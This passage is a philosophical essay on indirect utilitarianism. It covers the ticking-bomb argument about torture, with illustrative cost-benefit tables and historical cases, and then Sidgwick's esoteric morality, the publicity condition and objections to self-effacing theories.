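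Gray later turned against the liberalism he had defended. In *Liberalisms* (1989) and in a postscript to the second edition of his book on Mill (1996), he argued that the principle of liberty cannot settle disputes, because people with different ideas of a good life disagree about what counts as harm. He also came to think that human goods are too diverse to add into a single total, which would leave no general happiness for the rules to maximise. And he denied that everyone needs a life of free choice to flourish, since people have lived well in traditional societies that offered little of it. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he proposed that liberals seek terms on which different ways of life can coexist peacefully, instead of one ideal for all.

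Mill could answer part of this criticism by saying that he applied the principle of liberty only to societies whose members could improve through free and equal discussion, and that people in such societies who cannot choose how to live are usually worse off. But Gray's criticism shows how much the bar on direct appeals to utility depends on what makes people's lives go well. If that differs between societies, a right that serves well-being in London may not serve it everywhere, and a utilitarian would have to defend the right separately in each society.

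## Torture: the general ban and the exceptional case

Few rights are protected as firmly as the right to be free from torture. The UN Convention against Torture, which more than 170 countries have joined, accepts "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" as a justification. Scheppele (2005) points out in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"* that the ban applies even in war and every other public emergency.

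Utilitarians can easily support a general ban on torture, because it causes terrible suffering and seldom does any good. They find it harder to explain why officials should obey the ban on the rare occasion when torture would save many lives. The argument concerns torture used to get information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* defines torture roughly as deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on a defenceless person, generally to break the person's will.

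### The ticking bomb

In the standard example, the police have caught a man who has hidden a bomb in a large city. It will explode within hours and kill thousands of people. He refuses to say where it is, and the police can find out in time only by torturing him. Most people who hear the story think the police should torture him.

Bentham worked out an early version in manuscripts that he never published. In the late 1770s he accepted torture in narrow cases. Officials would have to prove, to the standard of a criminal conviction, that the prisoner could tell them what they wanted to know. The matter would have to be urgent and important, the law would have to limit the pain, and the method would have to leave as little lasting pain as possible. He also wanted to withhold the power in most cases of crimes against the government, because people whom a government calls traitors may be the public's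 best friends. In 1804 he imagined a criminal who knows where a hundred innocent people are suffering torture, and asked who would spare the criminal and abandon the hundred.

Kleinig (2005), in *Ticking Bombs and Torture Warrants*, lists six assumptions behind the modern ticking-bomb example: the police know that there is a bomb, they must act at once, the threatened harm is enormous, only torture is likely to get the information, the prisoner created the threat, and the police will very probably be able to stop the explosion once he talks.

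Mayerfeld's *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture* (2008) explains the philosopher Henry Shue's objection that the example adds advantages that real cases lack, such as certainty about the prisoner's guilt, and leaves out drawbacks that they have, such as the need to train torturers. The legal philosopher David Luban argued in 2005 that the example also disguises the choice governments face. We imagine one official making one decision in an emergency, but governments have to decide whether to have a practice of torture, with trained staff and routines.

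Buha (2010), in *Rule Utilitarian and Deontologist Perspectives on Comparisons of Torture and Killing*, counts seven judgements that officials must get right. The threat must be real, imminent and grave enough. The suspect must know how to stop it, torture must make him talk, what he says must be reliable, and the torturer must be able to tell truth from lies. If the judgements are independent and officials have a 90% chance of getting each one right, their chance of getting all seven right is about 48%. If the chance for each is 80%, it falls to about 21%.

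Mayerfeld adds that nobody has ever verified a real ticking-bomb case. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who works on the ethics of killing, thinks this misses the point of the example. In *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, he defends imaginary cases because they remove distracting details and so let us test a principle. The ticking bomb shows that most of us do not believe torture is wrong in every conceivable case. That is a fair defence of using the example to test principles, but it has no bearing on which policy a government should have.

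### What a permission is worth

To compare a permission with a ban that everyone obeys, we can take the gains and losses behind Heiner's reliability condition and subtract a standing cost, *K*:

*p* × *r* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *w* × *l* − *K*

Here the exception to the rule is torturing a suspect. A true case is one in which torture would get information in time to prevent an attack, so *p*, the share of such cases, is small if torture seldom works. *w* is now the chance that interrogators torture a suspect in any other case, and the other letters keep their meanings. The standing cost comes from having the permission at all, and includes training and keeping torturers, the spread of torture to purposes the permission never covered, and lost trust in the police and courts.

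The table applies the formula to 1,000 suspects using two sets of invented figures. One unit is the harm of torturing one person for nothing.

| | True cases fairly common | True cases rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True cases among 1,000 suspects | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of torture in a true case | 50% | 30% |
| Good done, at 200 units for each attack prevented | +1,000 | +60 |
| Chance of torture in other cases | 5% | 20% |
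| Harm done by needless torture | −50 | −200 |
| Standing cost | −500 | −500 |
| Result of permitting torture | +450 | −640 |

If true cases are fairly common, the permission does more good than harm, even though interrogators torture about ten people for nothing per attack prevented. The number of true cases matters most. Reducing it from ten to one, with the other figures in that column unchanged, turns the gain of 450 into a loss of 450. The permission would also do more harm than good if the standing cost, *K*, rose above about 950. In the other column, the ban would be better even if *K* were zero.

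These terms also affect each other. Suppose interrogators start with the 1,000 likeliest suspects and later apply the same permission to 10,000, without finding any more true cases. The good they do is still 1,000 units, but the harm of needless torture rises from 50 to 500, which together with the standing harm cancels the gain. A permission that works well at first can therefore fail because officials use it on weaker evidence.

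Defenders of torture can always reply by assuming a bigger bomb. In the second column, the permission would break even once preventing an attack did about 2,330 units of good instead of 200, and a nuclear bomb would do far more harm than that. But nobody can estimate how often torture would stop a nuclear bomb, because it has never done so. The result then depends on multiplying an enormous benefit by a tiny probability that people can only guess.

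### How far a permission spreads

In 1987 an Israeli commission led by Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, found that officers of the Shin Bet security service had used force on suspects for years and lied about it in court. To end the lying, the commission allowed "moderate physical pressure" as an exception for emergencies, relying on the example of the ticking bomb. Kleinig writes that this exception led to almost routine torture. In 1998 the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem estimated that Shin Bet interrogated between 1,000 and 1,500 Palestinians a year and tortured about 85% of them, which is far too many for every case to have involved a ticking bomb.

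In 1999 Israel's High Court ruled that Shin Bet had no authority to use several of its interrogation methods, including violent shaking, painful positions and sleep deprivation. But the court let interrogators plead necessity if they were charged with using force in an emergency. Prosecutors hardly ever brought charges. Between 2001 and the early 2020s, officials received more than 1,400 complaints about Shin Bet interrogators and opened only a handful of criminal investigations.

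The UN Committee against Torture reviewed Israel in November 2025 and adopted its *Concluding observations on the 6th periodic report of Israel* (2025). According to Middle East Eye, the committee was deeply concerned by reports of a "de facto state policy of organised and widespread torture", which had grown much worse since the Gaza war began in October 2023. It also criticised Israel for having no specific crime of torture and for letting officials escape responsibility by pleading necessity. Firstpost reports that 75 Palestinians had died in custody since the war began and that the committee asked Israel to disclose the "special means" its interrogators use. Israel rejected the accusations.

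The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel's *Torture as State Policy* (2025) argues that the state has dismantled safeguards that had protected Palestinian detainees at least in name. A year later, the organisation published a study of complaints against Shin Bet from 2016 to 2026. Most of the detainees in these cases reportedly confessed under torture or other unlawful treatment, and the confessions helped convict them (Hürriyet Daily News, *Report accuses Israel of using torture to secure Palestinian convictions*). Zubelli (2026), in *Israel 'chancela tortura' de prisioneiros palestinos para extrair confissões, diz relatório*, adds that a new death penalty law makes a wrongful conviction potentially irreversible. These confessions concern past crimes, so obtaining them is unrelated to finding a bomb.

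This record doesn't isolate the effect of the permission. Shin Bet officers used force before 1987, when no rule allowed it, and the worst reports date from a war that began 24 years after the court's ruling. The human rights groups also campaign against the practices they describe, and they hear mainly from people with complaints. Even so, Israel's experience is good evidence that *w* can be high under a rule written for emergencies. It also shows that a legal ban does little if officials can plead necessity and seldom face trial.

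Other governments have used the same argument. Scheppele cites General Albano Harguindeguy, who defended the torture of the Argentine regime's opponents in the 1970s by describing a bomb in an apartment building with 200 people inside. Mayerfeld says the French army's defenders did the same in the Algerian War.

The American psychologist Jean Maria Arrigo argued in 2004 that keeping torture available for emergencies is likely to do serious ongoing harm. The state must find out in advance which methods make people talk, train interrogators to use them, and recruit doctors and lawyers to support the interrogators. It must do this even if no emergency ever occurs, and doing so corrupts the professions involved. Buha draws on this argument and adds that torture turns the communities it affects against the state and often leaves the torturers with severe psychological trauma.

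Permitting torture may also change how security services do the rest of their work. In a model by the economists Mialon, Mialon and Stinchcombe, a law that allows torture when the evidence against a suspect is strong may lead an agency to put less effort into other ways of preventing attacks. It may also give the agency more reason to torture suspects when the evidence is weak. The model shows how this could happen, but not how often it does.

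### Does torture get the truth?

In December 2014 the US Senate's intelligence committee published a summary of its study of the CIA's secret prisons. The CIA had held at least 119 people after the attacks of September 2001, and at least 26 of them did not meet its own standard for detention. The CIA used its harshest methods, including waterboarding, on at least 39, and seven of those gave it no intelligence while in custody. The committee examined the CIA's 20 most prominent claims that these methods had worked and rejected all of them. It found that the CIA had paid $81 million to a company run by the two psychologists who designed the methods, neither of whom had experience as an interrogator.

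The committee's Republican members and the CIA disputed the study's conclusions, and the CIA maintained that its prisoners had provided information that saved lives. But the agency's director, John Brennan, said nobody could know whether the harsh methods had produced that information. The study is therefore strong evidence that the CIA exaggerated its successes, but weaker evidence that torture never works.

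In *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, Baliga and Ely (2016) explain why even a suspect who knows something may keep silent. The torturer cannot credibly promise to stop once the suspect talks, because talking proves that the suspect has information, and the torturer will want the rest of it. He also cannot credibly threaten to continue for as long as the suspect stays silent. Each time a suspect endures torture without talking, it becomes more likely that he knows nothing, and torturing someone who knows nothing is cruel and wastes the torturer's time. A suspect who understands this has good reason to hold out.

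Suppose each session of torture leaves the suspect and the torturer each 1 unit worse off. In Baliga and Ely's model, the torturer then begins a series of *k* sessions only if he is at least *k*/(*k* + 1) sure the suspect has information. One session requires 50% confidence, three require 75%, and nine require 90%. A suspect never gives up information worth more to him than avoiding the torture, so a torturer who is 90% sure can get at most 9 units, even if the suspect's secret is worth 1,000. If the torturer could commit to a plan in advance and had enough time, he could expect to gain 800 units.

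Baliga and Ely show that the value of torture falls further if the torturer can reconsider more often, and disappears if he can reconsider continuously. A ticking bomb also lowers its value. Having harsher methods available can make mild ones less effective, because a suspect who talks to avoid sleep deprivation expects the torturer to move on to waterboarding.

Real suspects in agony may not reason like this, and a torturer who does not mind torturing innocent people can credibly threaten to continue. Baliga and Ely consider using specialists who enjoy torture. Such a specialist will continue even if a suspect probably knows nothing, but he will not stop when a suspect cooperates. A state that hired these specialists to make torture more effective would be employing the people who make it dangerous to permit torture.

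Historical evidence supports this picture. The political scientist Ron Hassner studied the Spanish Inquisition's records from Toledo in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries and found that torture often produced reliable information, since people under torture named the same collaborators, places and practices as witnesses who had not been tortured. Opponents of torture who say that it never works are therefore wrong, as Steinhoff (2006) also insists in *Torture*. But the inquisitors worked slowly, often over months or years, with a permanent staff. They checked what they heard against other testimony and did not trust a confession made under torture without other evidence. They also had to be willing to torture anyone they suspected of withholding evidence. The inquisitors got results by accepting a very high *K*, and their methods would be useless to someone with an hour to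 find a bomb.

### What the law should say

After the attacks of September 2001, the American lawyer Alan Dershowitz proposed torture warrants, which would require interrogators to get a judge's permission before torturing anyone. Dershowitz argues that officials will torture in a real emergency whatever the law says, so it is better that they do it openly and answer for it. In the formula, a careful judge would lower *w*, and a public record might lower *K*.

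But a judge would know little more than the interrogators told her and would have to decide quickly. The closest American precedent is the secret court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents. Between 1979 and 2012 it approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected 11. The government may have submitted only strong applications, and the court often asked for changes, but these figures give little reason to expect that judges would refuse many requests to torture.

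Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, also think that a regulated permission would do more good than a ban. They compare torture to police use of deadly force, which the law allows in certain circumstances. Buha replies that an officer who shoots can usually see the threat, whereas an interrogator has to guess what is in a suspect's mind. Words such as "imminent", "catastrophe" and "suspect" are also vague enough for people under pressure to interpret them too broadly.

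Other writers would keep the ban absolute and decide what to do about an official who breaks it. The legal scholar Oren Gross thinks that an official who tortures in an extreme emergency should admit it publicly and leave the public to decide whether to punish or excuse him. The economist John Quiggin is stricter. In *The ticking bomb problem* (2004), he argues that if an emergency is serious enough to justify torture, it is serious enough for the torturer to give up his job and go to prison. The torturer should confess at once and plead guilty. A court might shorten his sentence if the danger was real, but it should not let him off. Few people would follow his example except in an equally extreme case.

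Suppose that under Quiggin's policy interrogators torture only 10% of the suspects in true cases and 0.1% of the others, because they expect to go to prison, and that *K* falls to 20 because the state trains nobody to torture. If true cases are fairly common, the total is about +179, compared with +450 under the permission in the table. If they are rare, it is about −1, compared with −640. A government that did not know which set of figures was right should therefore choose the permission only if it was at least 70% sure that true cases were fairly common, and nothing in the historical record justifies that much confidence.

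Readers of Quiggin's article objected that a jury might acquit a torturer who had saved a city, and that the acquittal would encourage others to torture. They also asked how it could be right to punish someone for doing what he should have done. An act utilitarian can answer, as Moore did, that letting him off would encourage imitators.

A 2002 case in Frankfurt shows how hard it is to apply such a policy. After a man kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy, Jakob von Metzler, the vice-president of the city's police, Wolfgang Daschner, ordered an officer to threaten the kidnapper with torture. The kidnapper quickly said where the boy was, but he had already killed him. Five of Kleinig's six assumptions seemed to hold, but the threat could not save the boy. A court convicted Daschner and gave him a suspended fine. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights found the punishment too light to deter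 others.

In *Liberal democratic torture*, the political theorist Steven Lukes doubts that a democracy can hold its torturers to account in this way. He compares torture with other wrongs that politicians commit for the public good, and argues that torture is the only one for which citizens cannot be expected to judge which acts were legitimate and punish the rest.

McMahan and Steinhoff argue that torture can be justified in principle but that the state should never authorise it. In their view, the justification does not depend on the number of lives saved. McMahan imagines a captured terrorist who has ordered his men to torture one innocent person. He thinks it could be permissible to torture the terrorist to stop this, even if the terrorist suffered more than his victim would have, because he is responsible for someone having to suffer. Steinhoff compares torture with self-defence. He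 thinks a victim may use her only weapon against an attacker even if it always causes him terrible pain and has a one in a million chance of stopping him.

Utilitarians cannot accept either argument. If an act of torture causes more suffering than it prevents, it does harm on balance, whoever deserves the suffering. And if terrible pain counts as 1 unit of harm and saving a life as 100 units of good, each shot from Steinhoff's weapon does 1 unit of harm for an expected gain of 0.0001. But all of these writers can support the same law. Mayerfeld reports that McMahan thinks the ban should have no exceptions, because governments could not authorise torture for ticking bombs without causing it to spread.

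### An interrogator with a real bomb

Suppose Ines is an interrogator in a country with Quiggin's law, and agrees that the ban does more good than any permission would. She questions a man she believes has planted a bomb. Torturing him will do 200 units of good if she is right and 1 unit of harm if she is wrong.

The risk of error gives Ines a good reason to keep small promises, but not to spare this man. Even if she is only 48% sure that she is right on all seven of Buha's points, torturing him has an expected gain of about 95 units. The ban does good mainly because permitting torture would do great continuing harm, and because interrogators dealing with thousands of suspects would torture many people on weak evidence. Ines cannot cause most of that harm by breaking the rule once, particularly if she confesses and goes to prison. The best reasons for the ban therefore apply to lawmakers,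 and hardly to her.

Smart would tell Ines to torture the man, since she can see that the rule is failing, and he could also tell the court to convict her.

Hare would want interrogators to find torture unthinkable, and one raised that way would probably refuse. He would have to admit that an archangel in her place would torture the man, but he could add that an interrogator who feels like an archangel is more often wrong. This gives Ines a reason to doubt her 48%. If the true figure for people as confident as she is were one in a thousand, the expected gain from torture would be −0.8 units and she should refuse.

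If Ines is right about the bomb but refuses to torture because it horrifies her, Parfit could call her refusal blameless wrongdoing. That defence works only if she could not have had a better character. The Israeli record suggests that few security services could train people to torture only when the bomb is real, but the defence fails if Ines is an unusual person who could have learned to do so.

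Rule consequentialists disagree about this case. The rule utilitarians whom Buha describes would have Ines apply the ban without recalculating, so she acts rightly if she refuses, whatever happens to the city. Hooker's disaster rule seems to require the opposite. But the best code might not extend that rule to torture, because interrogators who accepted the extension would too often believe they faced a disaster. If the code leaves torture out, Hooker's theory requires Ines to let thousands of people die. If it includes torture, officials' moral education will teach them the exception that the law is meant to keep from them. The law and the moral code can differ, but Ines has to follow both with the same habits.

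### A ban that does not rest on figures

Many opponents of torture think it is a mistake to weigh its good and bad effects at all. Scheppele holds that torture is always wrong, because even a terrorist has a dignity that others must respect. Kleinig describes how a torturer uses a person's body and loves to make him betray what matters most to him. On this view, if a government tortures a man for nothing, the wrong it does him depends little on whether torture later spreads to others.

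Steinhoff doubts that this makes torture worse than killing, which most people accept in self-defence and war. He imagines a dictator who forces a prisoner to either kill one of ten others or torture one of them for two hours. If the prisoner refuses, all ten will die. The ten would surely prefer the torture. Mayerfeld answers that we misrepresent torture when we rank it against death. Many victims have feared it more than death, and some have killed themselves.

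Bentham's example of the hundred innocents is harder to answer, because refusing to torture leaves other people being tortured. Opinio Juris' *Is Torture Always Wrong?* summarises five replies by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who supports an absolute ban but admits that it is hard to defend. The absolutist can leave the consequences to God, or hold the criminals responsible for them. She can say that torture taints whatever good it brings, or that a moral rule, like a rule of a game, excludes appeals to the goal. Or she can allow exceptions when the consequences are bad enough, but then the ban is no longer absolute. These replies leave open what the hundred victims should think of an official who could have rescued them.

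In the Carnegie Council's *Torture, Rights, and Values* (2008), the philosopher David Rodin accepts that, in theory, a man who planted a bomb may have lost his right not to be tortured, much as an attacker loses his right not to be killed. He argues that the ban would still apply, because it also expresses what a society values. Officials hold their power on behalf of the people, so a society that rejects cruelty can deny them the authority to be cruel in its name, even to protect it.

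An indirect utilitarian could support much of this. She can want a law without exceptions, officials who never calculate whether torture would do more good than harm, and a public that is horrified by torture, because she expects such a society to do more good. But she would have to change her mind if genuine exceptional cases became common and torture became reliable, whereas an absolutist would not. Rodin's ban also depends on what a society values, which could change. David Luban, who replied to his lecture, worried that our commitment to rejecting torture is too weak to support an absolute ban.

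## Can the theory be taught openly?

An indirect utilitarian who wants the public to be horrified by torture has a reason not to tell people that she thinks torture could sometimes be right. The same problem arises with lies and broken promises. If people do more good when they don't think as utilitarians, utilitarianism may imply that its believers should keep the theory to themselves, or even stop believing it.

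### Sidgwick's secret

Sidgwick faced this problem in Book IV, chapter 5 of *The Methods of Ethics*. He assumed that people are generally happier when they tell the truth, keep their promises and obey the law. But a utilitarian will find exceptions to these rules, and some exceptions are safe only for people with unusual intellect, temperament or character. A community of enlightened utilitarians would accept such exceptions, but trying to introduce them in the utilitarian's actual community might weaken ordinary morality more than it improved it. So the utilitarian has to consider who will follow his advice or example, which depends on how public he makes it.

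Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints Sidgwick's conclusions. Sidgwick held that a utilitarian may be right to do, and privately recommend, what he would be wrong to advocate openly, and to teach one group what he would be wrong to teach another. He may also be right to do in secret what would be wrong in public and, if he can count on perfect secrecy, even what he should not recommend to a friend.

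Suppose 1,000 people keep a strict rule against lying. Fifty of them judge so well that each would do 20 more units of good over a lifetime by making exceptions. Each of the other 950 would do 10 fewer.

| Who learns that a lie can be right | Who then makes exceptions | Change in total good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Nobody | 0 |
| Only the 50 good judges | The 50 | +1,000 |
| Everyone, with the advice that only good judges should lie | The 50 and half of the others | −3,750 |
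| Everyone, with the advice to judge for themselves | Everyone | −8,500 |

The secret does the most good, but only if the other 950 don't know it exists. If they heard that good judges may lie, many would consider themselves good judges, as in the third row. Sidgwick therefore concluded, in a book available to the public, that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". He added that a utilitarian might reasonably want ordinary people to avoid the system altogether, because they would get bad results from its vague and complicated calculations.

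### A theory that tells people not to believe it

Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it tells everyone to believe some other theory instead. He thought consequentialism was probably only partly self-effacing, because things might go better if some people did not believe it, but probably not if nobody did. One reason to agree is that somebody has to notice when the replacement beliefs stop working. Similarly, the sailors in Mill's example can rely on a nautical almanac, but somebody has to know enough astronomy to calculate new tables when the old ones run out.

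Parfit denied that a self-effacing theory must be false. He separated the question of which theory we ought morally to try to believe from the question of which is true or best justified. A heart patient might live longer if she overestimated her chances of recovery. That would be a good reason to encourage her overestimate, but it would not make it accurate.

Williams conflated the two questions in a 1972 argument. He wrote that if utilitarianism is true, it is probably better that people not believe it, and if it is false, it is certainly better that they not believe it, so disbelief is better either way. Eggleston (2013) points out in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* that "better" means having better effects in the first case and being more accurate in the second, so nothing follows about whether the theory is true.

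Railton makes the same point by imagining an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity terribly to the extent that people do not use a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton thinks this counts in consequentialism's favour, because it shows that consequentialists can distinguish what makes a theory true from what makes it worth accepting. He also imagines a second demon who increases abuse and manipulation whenever people follow Kant's categorical imperative, the principle of acting only on rules that one could will everyone to follow. A Kantian who insisted on teaching Kant's ethics would then be helping to cause the kind of treatment that Kantians condemn.

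The demon examples answer the objection that a self-effacing theory must be false, but not the worry that the 50 good judges in the table are treating the other 950 badly.

### Must a moral theory be public?

Rawls gave the best-known form of the publicity condition, which requires a true moral theory to be one that people can openly teach and acknowledge. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose to govern their society if they assumed that everyone would know the principles and know that others accept them. He argues that this shared knowledge should have good effects and help keep the society stable. General compliance is not enough to meet the condition, because people might all follow a principle without knowing that the others do.

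The idea goes back to Kant, who thought a political plan must be wrong if it could succeed only by staying secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant applied this test specifically to politics, and that passing it does not show a plan is right.

Eggleston examines several reasons for requiring every moral theory to meet the publicity condition. Kurt Baier held that an esoteric morality is a contradiction in terms. But if morality is public by definition, utilitarians can say that they are offering something else and ask whether people should follow that instead. Rawls doesn't argue from definitions and says only that the condition seems reasonable, which a utilitarian can deny.

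Eggleston also argues that the publicity condition begs the question. People cannot choose to believe or disbelieve a theory at will, but they can do things that change beliefs, such as founding schools, going to church or entering therapy. A self-effacing theory tells people to do such things when they would lead everyone to stop believing the theory. So the publicity condition forbids a theory to recommend certain acts, whatever their results. That is a moral claim, so anyone who makes it must defend it against utilitarianism instead of using it to rule utilitarianism out.

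He also argues that almost no theory meets the condition. Suppose a theory requires people to prevent a disaster when they can do so with little sacrifice, and someone can prevent one only by doing something that will make everyone stop believing the theory. The theory then requires her to do it, and so fails to meet the condition. Kant's own theory also fails if everyone would stop believing it unless someone told a lie that it forbids. The only theories that meet the condition put being believed ahead of everything else, including people's lives, and nobody holds such a theory.

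This refutes the strictest form of the condition, which a theory can violate in a single imaginary case. But a Kantian will never meet Eggleston's case, whereas Sidgwick thought secrecy would be right in his own society. Eggleston accepts that a looser condition about the actual world might be useful for comparing theories, and he quotes the American philosopher David Brink, a defender of utilitarianism, as saying that violating publicity in the actual world would make a theory less plausible. Utilitarians therefore still have to show that their theory does not require much secrecy in practice.

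### Government House

Williams objected to the society that Sidgwick's advice would produce. A small elite would know the real standard of right and wrong and manage everyone else, who would live by simpler rules that they took to be the truth. In 1982 Williams and the economist Amartya Sen called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors.

The complaint applies even if the elite is kind and honest. Philip Pettit, who has defended both consequentialism and republicanism in politics, holds that people are unfree if someone has arbitrary power over them, even a kindly master who never uses it. Eggleston replies that Pettit counts power as arbitrary only when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people subject to it, so his view may permit secrecy if secrecy sometimes serves those interests. This reply is weak, because people cannot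 force a group to serve their interests if they do not know what the group is doing.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argue that consequentialism implies that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or advocate openly, and that accepting this helps explain why we should be consequentialists even if we disapprove of some of the theory's implications. Like Hare's reply about the sheriff and the lynch mob, this defence is open to doubt. If consequentialists can explain away every feeling against their theory as useful, such feelings can no longer test the theory, and they need another test.

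Hooker, whose rule consequentialism accepts the publicity requirement, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He thinks moral rules must be suitable for teaching, for guiding how people respond to each other's conduct, and for justifying that conduct to others. If we judge everything by its consequences, an act could be right even though others ought to blame and punish the person who did it and nobody ought to recommend it in private. In *Ideal Code, Real World* he had called deceiving people about morality for their own good "paternalistic duplicity", and thought it wrong even if it did the most good.

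Act utilitarians already accept most of this. Smart thought we should sometimes praise people for wrong acts and avoid blaming them for others. So Hooker's reply mainly shows that the two sides disagree about what it means to call an act wrong. Hooker takes it as a claim about what people may demand of each other. Sidgwick's defenders take it as a report of what would have done the most good, and they can hold that some facts of this kind are better left unsaid.

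De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that Hooker cannot avoid secrecy either, because his code requires people to prevent disasters, and sometimes only a secret act will prevent one. Hooker can partly answer this, because a public rule can permit secret acts. The police hide the addresses of protected witnesses, for example, but the rule that allows this is public. Sidgwick, by contrast, wanted to hide the rule itself. Torture is a harder case if interrogators cannot be trusted with an exception for disasters, because Hooker must then either leave the exception out of the code and accept that some disasters will happen, or allow a rule that only a few people know.

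The example of the 1,000 people suggests a utilitarian objection to Government House that does not appeal to freedom or respect. Someone has to decide who the 50 good judges are, and since the rest must not know about the scheme, the group will have to choose its own members. The scheme does more harm than good if fewer than 17 of the 50 judge well. If good judges are as rare and hard to identify as they were among the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, a group chosen for its members' confidence might easily contain fewer than 17.

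Secrets can also be discovered. If discovery would destroy trust worth 12,000 units, keeping the secret is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in twelve, even if all 50 people are excellent judges. Hooker reports that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons to be open about ethics in most circumstances.

People may also stop believing anyone who admits to favouring secrecy. The economist Bryan Caplan noted in *Singer and the Noble Lie* that Singer now suggests people give about 10% of their income, though he once asked far more of the rich. Caplan suspects that Singer still believes the stricter view and hides it because it puts people off, and he takes the secrecy paper as strong confirmation. Singer wrote in 2002 that we ought to advocate a milder morality if that would do more good than advocating a very demanding one.

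The evidence against Singer is thin, since he has said in print that people ought to give more than the share he publicly asks for. He also doesn't hide the doctrine of secrecy. Caplan's *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* reprints an exchange in which an interviewer asked Singer about the doctrine and he recommended the book that devotes a chapter to it. But Caplan's suspicion is natural, and Singer can't dispel it with a denial, because a utilitarian with something to hide would also deny it.

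### Wiland's dilemma

The American philosopher Eric Wiland thinks that indirect utilitarianism has serious problems even if it is taught openly. In one argument, he distinguishes six versions of the view and claims that none works. He says the weaker versions face the same paradox as direct utilitarianism, that people cannot maximise happiness if they are trying to. The stronger ones violate the principle that a person ought to do something only if she can do it intentionally.

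Suppose Nora keeps her promises because she has worked out that this does the most good. She is still trying to do the most good, so if trying leads people to do less, she will do less too. Now suppose she gives up the aim completely and does the most good as a result. She cannot do this intentionally, because whenever she tries she does less. By Wiland's principle, a person ought to do something only if she can do it intentionally, so it is false that Nora ought to do the most good, as utilitarianism says she should. The principle is plausible because we would not say that a man who does not know a safe's combination did wrong by failing to open it, even though he might have opened it by luck.

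Railton's tennis player suggests an answer to the weaker versions of the paradox. He aims to win over the season, which does not spoil his play as trying to win at each moment would. Juan is committed to morality in the same way. He seldom asks whether his life is morally defensible, but he would change it if he came to think it was not. So the paradox threatens only those people for whom even this distant kind of aiming does harm. Railton allows that there may be such people when the aim is their own happiness, but nobody has shown that there are many when the aim is the general good.

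Someone for whom even distant aiming does harm would need one of the stronger versions, and Railton's account is a less complete answer here. He counts an act as available to a person if she would succeed in doing it if she tried. When Juan visits a sick friend, he intends to cheer him up. If the visit also does more good than anything else he could do, he has intentionally done the act that utilitarianism requires, without thinking of it in those terms. In the same way, a traveller can intentionally catch the 10.40 without knowing it is the last train.

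Wiland could reply that the man with the safe could also have dialled the right six digits intentionally, and we still don't think he ought to have done so. The example works because he had no way of knowing which digits were right. But many act utilitarians judge acts by their actual results, so they already accept requirements that nobody could know about. Smart held that the man who pulled Hitler out of a river in 1938 did the wrong thing. These utilitarians have to reject Wiland's principle as a claim about which available act is best, though they can keep it as a principle about blame. Having to reject it does count against their view, but this is true of all act utilitarians who judge by actual results, whether or not they are indirect.

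### Choosing how to choose

Wiland's other argument is about how an indirect utilitarian gets her decision procedure. Parfit and Railton ask which dispositions to have instead of which act to do. Wiland (2008), in *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories*, replies that whatever makes people fail when they try to do what a theory recommends can also make them fail when they try to adopt the dispositions it recommends, because the trouble comes from choosing itself. Wiland (2010), in *The Limits of Maximization*, concludes that indirect consequentialists treat decision procedures exactly as direct ones treat acts, and that consequentialism defeats itself after all.

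He is right that the same kinds of mistake can happen twice. When Nora decides how strict to be about promises, she may be short of time, know too little, or favour a rule that suits her. If she tries to avoid this by first choosing a good method for choosing rules, she has to choose that method too, and so on without end. Railton answers a similar regress, about how long to deliberate, by saying that people should rely on habits they already have.

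However, the mistakes need not be equally large. If Nora reviews her rule about promises in a quiet week rather than on Friday night, she can look back on many cases and ask other people about theirs. Evidence from many cases can average out one-off errors but not a lasting bias, so a landlord who reflects calmly for a month may still settle on rules that suit landlords.

Nora also doesn't have to choose perfectly. Suppose she would do 900 units of good over her life by judging each case, 1,000 by following the best procedure open to her, and 960 by following the one she picks. She has made a mistake, but she still does better than she would by judging each case. Wiland's argument shows that an indirect utilitarian will probably fall short of the best, but nearly everyone does under any demanding theory. To show that her theory is self-defeating, he would have to show that she would have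 done better by not believing it.

The argument is stronger when choosing would be a problem even if the choice were correct. A woman who decides to love her husband because loving husbands does good is as cold about loving him as Railton's John is about helping his wife. But people rarely acquire love or honesty by choosing them. Their parents bring them up to be honest, and they fall in love. An indirect utilitarian only has to leave these attachments alone unless they do serious harm, and to bring up her own children in the same way.

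### A theory that everyone knows and few people consult

Parents and schools could teach children the utilitarian criterion together with the rules, and explain why people who make their own exceptions usually do harm. This is an alternative both to teaching everyone to calculate and to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's secret code. Sidgwick imagined something similar in his enlightened community. According to *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation*, everyone there would recognise utilitarian reasons as valid and could check them, so nobody would govern anyone else by a hidden standard.

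This would also answer an objection to the indirect view that Eggleston lists, that it cannot serve as the whole of a society's public morality. Kang (2008), in *A Standard of Rightness or a Decision Procedure*, warns that if utilitarianism gives up this public role, the damage may outweigh the protection that indirectness offers. If the theory were taught openly, people would still use the criterion to debate which rules to have, and the rules would govern everyday life.

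Suppose that all 1,000 people learn this package, and that everyone keeps the rule against lying except for 40 poor judges who take the criterion as permission to lie. The total falls by 400 units, whereas a perfectly kept secret would have raised it by 1,000. Openness still does better than secrecy if the chance of discovery is above about 12%. It also helps more people notice when a rule has stopped working. If someone spotted an outdated rule and each of the 1,000 people gained half a unit as a result, the gain of 500 units would exceed the 400 lost through the poor judges.

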